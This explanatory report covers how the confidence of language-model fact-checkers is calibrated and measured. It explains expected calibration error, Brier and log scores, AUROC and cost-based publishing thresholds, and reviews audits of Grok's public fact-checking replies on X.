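# Calibrating the confidence of language models that check facts

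## What is calibration, and why does a fact-checker need it?

A language model used as a fact-checker takes in a claim, sometimes searches for evidence, and returns a verdict, usually true, false or not enough evidence. Many systems attach a confidence to the verdict, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the verdict is to be correct. Calibration is how closely those numbers match how often the verdicts are correct. If a well-calibrated system gives a thousand verdicts at confidence 0.8, about 800 of them are right. The idea comes from forecasting, where it should rain on about 20% of the days with a 20% chance of rain. Calibration matters for fact-checking because people don't have time to re-check every verdict by hand, so they need to be able to use the confidence to decide which ones to accept without review.

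### From token probabilities to a verdict

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

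p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

These probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, and the procedure doesn't look up whether the answer is true. But when the prompt asks for a verdict, the probabilities carry some information about it. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all tokens that indicate "True" and do the same for "False". Suppose the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the "False" tokens total 0.90 and the "True" tokens 0.06. The verdict is then "False", and one simple measure of confidence is the "False" share of the combined total, 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94. Other systems ask the model to write out its confidence as a number.

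The verdict is one step in a longer process. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) divides automated fact-checking into picking out claims worth checking, finding evidence, predicting whether the claim is true and, if an explanation is required, writing a justification. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), a single model carries out most of this process. It splits a complex claim into smaller ones, gathers and summarises evidence, and then produces the verdict and justification together. According to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), the 2026 round of CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks for fact-checking researchers, includes for the first time a task in which systems write the full fact-checking article.

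*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system in which a model has up to eight rounds to use a web search, two search tools for scholarly papers and a tool that runs code. The model then returns a verdict, a confidence, brief reasoning and a tag for the kind of source it relied on. If a search misses the one relevant document, the verdict can be wrong even when the later reasoning is sound, so a useful confidence has to cover the whole chain of steps, not only the last one.

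### The definition, and what it leaves out

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote down the definition that work on language models still uses. Applied to a fact-checker, it reads:

P(verdict is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of a pool of verdicts. A single verdict at 0.8 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.8 was the wrong confidence. No real system satisfies the equation exactly, and no finite test could confirm that one did, because hardly any two verdicts have the same confidence. Researchers therefore use approximations, which the next section describes.

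Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general result that a constant prediction equal to the average outcome is always calibrated.

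The constant 0.7 lacks discrimination, the tendency of correct verdicts to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination depends only on how the confidences are ranked. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps their ranking intact, though its calibration changes.

Confidence is the probability that the verdict is correct, not that the claim is true. Confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make. A verdict of "false" at confidence 0.9 means a 10% chance that the claim is true, if true and false are the only possible answers. Yang converts a confidence of p into a probability of truth of p for a claim the system confirms and 1 − p for one it refutes. An "uncertain" verdict becomes 0.5 whatever its confidence. This is more a convention than a measurement, because 90% confidence that the evidence is too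 thin doesn't indicate whether the claim is true. A newsroom that mistook the probability of truth for confidence and published only verdicts with high numbers would discard its most confident refutations.

A more accurate model can be less well calibrated than a less accurate one. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer image classifier from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on the same set of pictures. LeNet made more mistakes, but its average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the ResNet's average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the error measure by raising the network's confidence, but they don't claim to have proved that this is the cause.

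Something similar happens in language models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it also raised expected calibration error, the usual measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Weak models can be overconfident too. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on science questions. It got 31% right, with an average confidence of 0.90.

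*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 frontier models and one human volunteer, and scored each by the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (the Brier score, where lower is better). The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% right and scored 0.103. The volunteer got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. Greater accuracy can improve a Brier score even when confidence is uninformative. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) notes that if two models both report a confidence of 1.0 on every answer, the more accurate one scores better. Since the volunteer nearly matched Gemini's score despite being twelve percentage points less accurate, the volunteer's confidences must have been more informative. Five of the 15 models scored worse than a guesser who picks answers at random and reports 25% confidence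 each time.

A publisher choosing a model cannot simply look up how well calibrated it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### When to publish without review

The practical use of a calibrated number is a decision rule. Suppose a wrong published verdict costs W and sending a verdict to a human reviewer costs R. Assume too that the reviewer always gets it right and that a correct published verdict costs nothing. At confidence c, a calibrated verdict is wrong with probability 1 − c, so publishing it costs (1 − c) × W on average. Publishing beats review when

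(1 − c) × W < R, which rearranges to c > 1 − R/W.

This is a form of Chow's rule, from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule using the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. With R = 1 and W = 20, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95.

If the system is overconfident, and the verdicts it states at 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, publishing one carries an average loss of 0.20 × 20 = 4, against 1 for review. The newsroom then loses four times what it needed to, even though its rule and arithmetic are correct. Underconfidence is less harmful here, because the loss from an unnecessary review can never exceed R, while the loss from a bad publication can come close to W. For example, if verdicts stated at 0.90 are right 98% of the time, the newsroom loses 1 by reviewing a verdict when publishing it would have lost 0.40 on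 average.

Three imaginary fact-checkers show how calibration and discrimination work together. Each gets 80 of 100 verdicts right, with the same costs and the same threshold of 0.95.

| Fact-checker | Confidence | Calibrated? | Published without review | Cost per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.80 on every verdict | Yes | 0 | 100 |
| Sorted | 0.98 on 50 verdicts (49 right), 0.62 on 50 (31 right) | Yes | 50 | 70 |
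| Inflated | Same verdicts as Sorted, at 1.00 and 0.96 | No | 100 | 400 |

Flat is calibrated but saves nothing, because every verdict goes to a reviewer. Sorted saves 30% of the reviewing bill. Inflated separates its good verdicts from its bad ones exactly as well as Sorted does, but costs nearly six times as much.

For one decision with fixed penalties, a good ranking and a well-placed threshold are enough, even without calibration. Anyone with a stock of already checked verdicts could notice the problem with Inflated, raise the threshold to 0.98, and get the same result as Sorted. Even with calibrated numbers, Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a verdict falls, so a newsroom whose threshold is 0.95 would treat verdicts at 0.96 and 0.99 the same way.

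A fact-checker needs calibrated confidence because some errors do more harm than others. An error about a drug dose is worse than one about a football score, so the threshold rises to 0.99 at W = 100 and falls to 0.75 at W = 4. A calibrated confidence works at both thresholds without retuning. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) state this exactly in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. Predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if no decision maker, however they weigh different errors, could do better by consistently swapping one action for another (for example, reviewing wherever they had published) than by treating the predictions as true probabilities. For a single verdict, a calibrated 0.85 means accepting the claim with about a 15% expected error, as Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) explain in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making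 with Large Language Models*.

### Confident errors at scale

W is hard to estimate, partly because it covers two different harms, endorsing a falsehood and discrediting an accurate report. Most correction efforts aim at falsehoods. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined both "true" and "false" verdicts from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which replies publicly when a user asks under a post whether it is true. They drew a 10% sample of these requests from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a true or false verdict, it called 51.4% true.

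Those are Grok's own verdicts and may be wrong, although a search-based model from Perplexity agreed with roughly four in five of a sample. If the split is roughly right, users doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones, so a mistaken "false" has as many chances to do damage as a mistaken "true". X has little in place to correct a mistaken "false", because its crowd-written Community Notes can appear under a post only to flag it as misleading, not to confirm it.

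Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren put the number of requests at 1,555,275. On 188 posts that professionals also rated, Grok matched a fact-checker's verdict 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers matched each other (59.3%). Their disagreement makes it somewhat uncertain what counts as "correct", in the definition of calibration, for contested posts. Many of the bot's answers reach only small audiences, according to Bobek and colleagues, whom Wack and Warren cite.

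Grok's answers give readers little help in deciding which ones to trust. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok gave no verdict on 2.1% of the posts it answered about and rated another 20% mixed, and only 30.4% of its answers named or linked a source. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Grok repeatedly said an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping was authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Copilot cited insufficient evidence. When the British charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content in circulation, multiple models returned misinformation, both before and after the charity had published its own articles on the subject.

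*Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), an audit by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es and the University of Jaén, shows how usable confidence estimates could help. Of 317 Grok replies about viral posts from the 2026 football World Cup, 59.9% were correct, 26.8% wrong and 13.2% partly correct. Grok was right in 69 of 72 replies about written claims (95.8%), but in only 121 of 245 about images and videos (49.4%). In one error, it answered "Yes, it looks real" about an AI-made video of a dog in a Brazil shirt.

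With W = 20, R = 1 and partly correct replies counted as wrong, the rule above gives an expected loss of about 0.83 for publishing a written-claim verdict, slightly less than the loss from a review, and about 10 for publishing an image verdict. Even a crude confidence score with two values, one for text and one for images, would send the verdicts responsible for nearly all the damage to a human reviewer. It is less certain that the text verdicts could go out unreviewed, since with only 72 replies the true rate of correct verdicts could easily be below 0.95.

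## How is calibration measured?

Measuring calibration requires knowing the system's confidence in each verdict and whether the verdict was right. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that no method can reliably measure calibration error from a model's outputs alone, even with a second model as judge. A well-calibrated system and a badly calibrated one can produce identical verdicts and confidences, so we need the correct answers to tell them apart.

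A test therefore starts with claims that people have already checked. Suppose a fact-checker has given verdicts on 100 such claims, using only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 |

Overall, 72 of the 100 verdicts are right.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

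A reliability diagram plots the share of correct verdicts against confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. In the example, the groups at 0.95 and 0.75 fall below the diagonal and the group at 0.55 is on it. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) traces the diagram back to weather forecasting. In 1920, Hallenbeck sorted six months of rain forecasts into ranges such as 10–20% and recorded how often it rained in each.

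Real confidences rarely repeat exactly, so researchers do what Hallenbeck did and group them into bins. The bins can have equal width (0.9 to 1.0, 0.8 to 0.9 and so on) or hold equal numbers of verdicts, as *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) explains. Expected calibration error is the average gap across the bins, weighted by the number of verdicts in each:

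ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

For the example, this gives 0.50 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.09, so confidence differs from accuracy by nine percentage points on average. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the diagram is still needed to show that the problem is overconfidence.

Some papers square the gaps, average them and take the square root of the result, which gives large gaps more weight. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses this version with 20 bins. The example scores 0.11 on this version instead of 0.09, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

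### The constant-confidence problem

Replacing all three confidences with 0.72, the overall share of right verdicts, reduces the calibration error from 0.09 to zero, because every verdict then falls in one bin where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.72. Anyone who knows a system's accuracy on a test set can get this result without looking at the claims, but a constant confidence doesn't help reviewers decide which verdicts to review.

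The Brier score is harder to game. With z = 1 for a right verdict and z = 0 for a wrong one, it is

Brier = (1/N) Σ (confidence − z)²

and lower is better. If a verdict's true chance of being right is p and the system reports c, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only (c − p)² depends on the reported confidence, and it is smallest when c = p. A measure whose expected score is best when the reported probability is honest is called a proper scoring rule.

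The fact-checker in the example has a Brier score of 0.2045. A constant confidence of 0.72 scores slightly better, at 0.2016. Replacing the confidence in each of the three groups with that group's actual accuracy (0.80, 0.70 and 0.55) improves the score to 0.1925. The corrected confidences therefore have a better Brier score than the constant, although both have zero calibration error.

It may seem odd that the constant beats the original confidences, which do carry some information. The meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition explains why. Write a for overall accuracy, and c_k and a_k for the confidence and accuracy of group k:

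- calibration term: Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − a_k)² = 0.0120
- resolution: Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − a)² = 0.0091
- outcome variance: a(1 − a) = 0.2016

The Brier score equals the calibration term minus resolution plus outcome variance: 0.0120 − 0.0091 + 0.2016 = 0.2045. Resolution measures how much the groups' accuracies differ from the average, and therefore how well the confidences separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

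Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each term is also a Brier score or a difference between two of them. Correcting the confidences would lower the fact-checker's score by 0.2045 − 0.1925 = 0.0120. Sorting the verdicts into groups lowers the score by 0.2016 − 0.1925 = 0.0091 compared with the constant, which is less than the 0.0120 that overconfidence adds.

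With real data, confidences can vary within a bin, and then the three terms of the decomposition don't add up exactly to the Brier score. If there are nearly as many bins as verdicts, replacing each confidence with its bin's accuracy fits the noise, so the possible improvement looks bigger than it is.

A more accurate model can get a better Brier score even if its confidences are uninformative, partly because outcome variance shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Expected calibration error has a similar weakness, because an overconfident model that becomes more accurate narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy even if its confidences stay the same.

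*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* found this pattern in practice. Across 40 comparisons of model pairs, larger differences in accuracy went with larger differences in calibration error (a correlation of −0.67). One remedy it proposes is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which typically keeps 78% of the questions. Another is to reweight one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's. With accuracy controlled in these ways, the model that had looked better calibrated was often the worse calibrated of the two.

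### The log score

The log score is another proper scoring rule. A verdict given with confidence c is penalized −ln(c) if it is right and −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong, and the score is the average penalty over all verdicts. Papers often call it negative log-likelihood. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), which tests systems that verify biomedical claims, reports it alongside the Brier score and calibration error.

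The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing near-certain wrong verdicts much more heavily. If the fact-checker reported 0.999 instead of 0.95 for its top group, the Brier score would worsen only from 0.2045 to 0.213, because the penalty for one wrong verdict is at most 1. The log score would worsen from 0.64 to 1.01. A single wrong verdict at confidence 1.0 makes the log score infinite, so evaluators who use it with stated confidences usually have to cap them at about 0.99, and the choice of cap then affects the result.

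*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score, including the Brier score and the log score, splits into terms for calibration, resolution and outcome variability.

### AUROC and the ranking of verdicts

AUROC measures discrimination and ignores calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

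AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

In the example, pairing each of the 72 right verdicts with each of the 28 wrong ones gives 72 × 28 = 2,016 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 909 pairs and ties in 688. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (909 + 344) / 2,016, or 0.62, which is slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

| Version of the same 100 verdicts | ECE | Brier | Log score | AUROC |
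|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.2045 | 0.643 | 0.62 |
| Constant: 0.72 | 0 | 0.2016 | 0.593 | 0.50 |
| Corrected: 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 | 0 | 0.1925 | 0.571 | 0.62 |

The correction changes the confidences but not their order, so AUROC stays at 0.62. A low AUROC is therefore harder to fix than a high calibration error. An evaluator with labelled examples can reduce calibration error by shifting confidences up or down, but this can't separate the 40 right verdicts at 0.95 from the 10 wrong ones, because they all shift by the same amount.

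The two kinds of measure can also rank methods differently in experiments. Abbasli and colleagues tested GPT-4o on trivia questions. Their method, which scores the individual claims in an answer, had a calibration error of 0.006, against 0.090 for a baseline that uses the probability of the generated text. The baseline, however, had the better Brier score (0.163 against 0.208) and the better AUROC (0.765 against 0.623). Calibration error alone would clearly favor the claim-scoring method, but the baseline would probably be better for picking out verdicts to review.

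Confidences can also separate right answers from wrong ones well despite high calibration error, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found in some models. GPT-4o did well on both measures on multiple-choice factual questions after its token probabilities were corrected. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a calibration error of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90.

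### What the bins conceal

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel inside a bin. Suppose that 17 of the 20 verdicts at 0.55 had been right, instead of 11. With the three groups in separate bins, the calibration error would be 0.15. With all 100 verdicts in one bin, mean confidence would be 0.81 and accuracy 0.78, so the error would be 0.03.

With unlimited data, binning can only understate the true calibration error, but *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that on a finite sample it can also overstate it, and that adding bins doesn't always make the estimate more accurate. Narrow bins hold few verdicts, and a bin with only three will almost always show a gap between confidence and accuracy, even if the system is well calibrated.

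Expected calibration error can also jump when confidences change too little to matter in practice. In the earlier example, every verdict has a confidence of 0.72 and the error is 0. If the right verdicts move up to 0.7201 and the wrong ones down to 0.7199, a bin boundary at 0.72 puts all the right verdicts in one bin and all the wrong ones in another, and the error rises to 0.40.

Błasiok and Nakkiran's smoothed calibration error removes the boundaries between bins. It takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each verdict and averages these differences around every point on the confidence scale, giving nearby verdicts more weight. It then averages the absolute values of these local averages. The method sets the width of the smoothing equal to the error it reports, so the evaluator has nothing to tune. If the smoothed error is 0.05, moving the confidences by at most 0.05 on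 average would be enough to calibrate them perfectly.

It's unclear how much this matters in practice. Chidambaram et al. (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared binned error with their own smoothed measure on image classifiers and found that the two tracked each other closely. Smoothing can also introduce distortions. Abbasli and colleagues report both kinds of error, and for HalluMeasure, a method that gives discrete scores, the smoothed figure is about half the binned one (0.037 against 0.072 for GPT-4o on trivia, 0.127 against 0.242 for Llama 3.1). This is probably because their formula uses an ordinary bell curve, and when a score is 0 or 1, about half the curve's weight falls outside the scale. Błasiok and Nakkiran prevent this by reflecting the curve back at the ends.

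### Small test sets

Chance alone produces some calibration error. If the fact-checker in the example were perfectly calibrated at 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, a test on 100 verdicts would still show an error of about 0.05 on average, because the number of correct verdicts in each group varies from sample to sample. With 1,000 verdicts, it would be about 0.015. A measured error of 0.04 on 100 verdicts is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. The convincing evidence in the example comes from the top group, where the fact-checker made ten mistakes in 50 verdicts at 0.95 instead of the expected two or three.

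Wang derives how small a difference in calibration error a test can detect. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

(L × ε / n)^(1/3)

where ε is the model's error rate, n is the number of test items and L limits how steeply the gap can change as confidence changes. With L = 1, the 100-verdict example gives (0.28 / 100)^(1/3), or about 0.14. That is a rough guide, but it suggests that 100 claims can't rank two fact-checkers whose errors are 0.09 and 0.05. Wang's own figures are about 0.08 for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, and 0.14 for GPQA Diamond, which has 198 hard science questions.

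The smallest detectable difference in calibration shrinks with the cube root of the number of checked claims, so halving it takes eight times as many claims. Differences in accuracy are much easier to detect. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 0.006 for accuracy and 0.028 for calibration. As models improve, the detectable difference in calibration grows relative to the error rate, because it only halves when errors become eight times rarer. Evaluators can detect smaller differences by choosing which verdicts to check according to the model's confidence, instead of checking a random sample. A newsroom, for example, might label extra verdicts near its publication threshold.

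### Scores crowded near 1

Language models often use only a small part of the confidence scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics questions from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers got high confidence as well.

Every measure based on bins is less informative when confidences are crowded together. If all confidences lie between 0.9 and 1.0, ten bins of equal width put every verdict in the same bin. Calibration error is then just the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, and the reliability diagram has a single point. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports nearly the same crowding in image classifiers, whose confidences mostly fell into one or two of 15 bins, and warns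 that the usual estimate of calibration error can then be too low. Bins with equal numbers of verdicts help if the confidences differ at all, for instance between 0.97 and 0.99, but not if the model writes 0.95 every time.

Calibration error can fall even while a model's confidence scores stay crowded around a few values. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained one of their models with a reward for calibration, the error fell but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its scores among those few values without getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

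A detailed claim can't be more probable than a claim it implies, so "she was born in Lyon in 1950" can't be likelier than "she was born in Lyon". None of the measures above checks whether a model's confidence follows this rule. Matta and colleagues tested something similar with two-step questions, comparing a model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence on the second step alone when given the answer to the first. Confidence estimated from repeated answers was higher on the whole question, the harder one, 31% of the time. Scores taken from a single answer seemed to break the rule only about 5% of the time, but they clustered at the extremes, which can make a model look more consistent than it is because two confidences that are both close to 1 hardly differ.

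### Three labels instead of two

The measures so far treat every verdict as right or wrong and look only at the confidence in the chosen label. Many fact-checkers choose among three labels, though, and may assign a probability to each, such as 0.50 for true, 0.10 for false and 0.40 for not enough evidence. This allows several definitions of calibration:

- Confidence calibration considers only the highest probability, whichever label it belongs to. Of all verdicts at 0.50, half should be right.
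- Top-label calibration, in the sense of *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), requires this separately for each verdict. Half of the "true" verdicts at 0.50 should be right, and half of the "false" verdicts at 0.50.
- Per-label (or classwise) calibration also covers the labels that weren't chosen. Of all claims given 0.40 for "not enough evidence", 40% should really lack evidence.
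- Multiclass calibration requires the full set of three probabilities to be right jointly.

The names of these definitions aren't used consistently. For example, the "top-label" error in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) ignores which label was ranked highest, so it corresponds to what this report calls confidence calibration. The definitions also aren't strictly ordered by strength. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) ranks per-label calibration as stronger than confidence calibration, but *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that in rare cases a classifier can satisfy the per-label definition and fail the confidence definition.

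The difference between the definitions matters to a newsroom. In the corrected version of the example, 40 of the 50 verdicts at 0.80 are right. Suppose 25 of them are "true" verdicts, with 24 right, and 25 are "false" verdicts, with 16 right. Confidence calibration is perfect, but an editor who mainly publishes debunkings would be relying on the "false" verdicts, which are right only 64% of the time.

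*Veri-R1* (2025) found that two claim-verification models were much less confident when the correct label was "not enough info" than when it was "support" or "refute". A single calibration score for all three labels could hide overconfidence on one label and underconfidence on another.

Checking each label separately requires more data. According to Wang's analysis, measuring calibration for a group that makes up 5% of cases takes 20 times as many test items as measuring it for all cases together. Checking each label also requires a probability for every label, which a model doesn't provide if it writes out only its confidence in the verdict.

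### Scoring "uncertain" verdicts

An "uncertain" verdict can mean the evidence doesn't settle the claim, a finding that may be right or wrong. It can also mean the system declines to answer. The two meanings need to be scored differently, but papers don't always distinguish them.

Yang tests a fact-checker on claims that are all either true or false, so an "uncertain" verdict never matches the reference answer. For calibration error, Yang counts each "uncertain" verdict as wrong but leaves its confidence unchanged. For the Brier score, Yang assigns each "uncertain" verdict a probability of 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false.

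Suppose the fact-checker in the example also returns ten "uncertain" verdicts at confidence 0.95, so it is nearly sure the evidence is too thin. Leaving them out keeps the calibration error at 0.09, while counting them as errors at 0.95 raises it to 0.17. If the reference answers have a third label and nine of the ten claims do lack evidence, the error is just under 0.09. Under Yang's rule the Brier score hardly changes, going from 0.2045 to 0.2086. The near doubling of calibration error comes entirely from a scoring convention that penalizes the system most when it is most confident that it shouldn't answer. This probably explains part of why Yang reports higher calibration error for a system allowed to answer "uncertain" than for versions forced to choose.

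The convention does less damage if the confidence attached to "uncertain" is low. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) keeps "unknown" answers in its reliability analysis. It reports that DeepSeek-R1 gave lower confidence to "unknown" and wrong answers than to right ones on a set of medical questions.

The system in *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) raises a different problem. It gives each claim one of three labels and can change any verdict with a confidence below 0.60 to "uncertain", which is also the correct label for claims that lack evidence. The system can therefore be scored as correct when it has only declined to answer. The original confidence also doesn't apply to the new verdict. If the system was 50% sure that a claim was true, 50% isn't the probability that the evidence is insufficient. The new verdict needs its own confidence before anyone can measure its calibration.

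The clearest practice is to report calibration measures only for verdicts of "true" or "false", along with coverage, the share of claims that got one of those verdicts. If "not enough evidence" can be a correct answer, the evaluator can score those verdicts separately.

### Which measure for which question

| Practical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Can an editor read 0.9 as "right nine times in ten"? | Expected calibration error, with the number of test claims |
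| Where on the scale is the system overconfident? | Reliability diagram |
| Does confidence help to pick out the wrong verdicts? | AUROC |
| Which of two ways of scoring the same verdicts is better overall? | Brier score, split into its terms |
| Is the system ever almost certain and wrong? | Log score |
| Which of two models has better confidences, if one is more accurate? | Calibration error or Brier score with accuracy matched |
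| Are "false" verdicts as trustworthy as "true" ones? | Top-label calibration error |
| How many claims can go out unreviewed at a given accuracy? | Selective accuracy and coverage |

For a newsroom that publishes only verdicts that meet a fixed confidence threshold, the most useful measure may be the share of those verdicts that are right, which is simpler than any of the measures above. If the newsroom in the example publishes everything at 0.95, one in five of its published verdicts will be wrong, rather than the one in twenty that the stated confidence implies. The calibration error of 0.09 understates this problem.

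## Where can a confidence score for a verdict come from?

A developer can get a confidence score for a verdict from the probability of the verdict word, the model's answer to a question about its own verdict, agreement among repeated runs, the model's internal activations, or the reasoning it writes before the verdict. These sources need different kinds of access to the model and can give very different scores for the same verdict.

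### The probability of the verdict word

Token probability is the source that takes the least extra computation, because the model calculates it anyway. As in the Sydney example, the confidence is the verdict's share of the combined probability of the "True" and "False" tokens. The developer needs an interface that returns these probabilities, usually as logarithms (logprobs). A logprob of −0.105, for example, is a probability of e^−0.105, or 0.90. The interface also has to return several alternative tokens, since "False", "false" and "FALSE" can be different tokens and a sum that omits one is too low. *CLSGen* (2026), a paper on getting probabilities out of language models, lists this sensitivity to tokenization as a known weakness.

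A bigger problem appears when the model reasons before it answers. Its overall probability of reaching a verdict is an average over every line of reasoning it might write:

p(verdict | claim) = Σ p(reasoning | claim) × p(verdict | claim, reasoning)

The interface returns only the probability of the verdict given the reasoning the model wrote in that run. Suppose the model's reasoning leads to "false" in seven runs out of ten and to "true" in the other three, and the model then writes the matching verdict with probability 0.999. Every run shows a confidence of 0.999, although the model reaches "false" only about 70% of the time.

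In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found scores like this when GPT-4.1-mini checked claims against evidence and returned its analysis and verdict in JSON, a structured format for software. On each of three public datasets, the verdict word had a probability above 0.999 on at least 99.4% of items. On FEVER, a standard set of claims about facts in Wikipedia, 95% of the wrong verdicts also had a probability above 0.999.

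Token probabilities can concentrate on one answer even when the model writes no reasoning. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, asked open models from five companies to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter whether they were right or wrong, though Mistral's models were an exception. Among models that reason before answering, gpt-oss and Magistral also put nearly all the probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which weigh several options in their reasoning, kept their probabilities spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are the cause, because the pattern varies with the company that made the model, but they could not test this.

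One workaround is to read the probabilities before the model reasons. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, did this with a model that forecasts news events. They inserted an empty reasoning block so that the model had to answer at once. A single pass gave almost the same spread of answers as sampling many immediate answers (a correlation of 0.982). But the immediate answer and the model's usual answer after reasoning were the same on only 67% of the test questions. On the rest, this confidence score would be for a different answer from the one the model finally gives.

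Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a long response doesn't give a useful confidence score. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.99, their product is 0.007, even if the response is correct. Müller and colleagues tested a more refined version, claim-conditioned probability, which first sorts the likely alternatives to each token by whether they would change the meaning. Its scores still fell towards zero on long answers, whether the answers were right or wrong.

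### Asking the model about its own verdict

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, asks the model to judge its own answer. As Müller and colleagues describe it, the model classifies the answer as (A) True or (B) False, and the confidence comes from the probabilities of those two labels. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses the probability of "A" alone. If a model assigns 0.90 to "A", 0.02 to "B" and the remainder to other tokens, this version gives 0.90, while dividing the probability of "A" by the total for both labels gives 0.98. A newsroom with a threshold of 0.95 would review the verdict if it used the first score and publish it if it used the second.

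The prompt has to ask whether the verdict is correct. If the verdict on the Sydney claim is "false" and the prompt asks whether the claim is true, a good model answers with a probability near zero, when the confidence in the verdict should be near one.

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) proposes a variant, P(Sufficient), which estimates the probability that the information so far is enough to establish the answer as the only correct one. This is closer to what a fact-checker needs to know before choosing between "false" and "not enough evidence", because a model can give a verdict fairly high confidence from memory even when the documents in front of it don't settle the claim.

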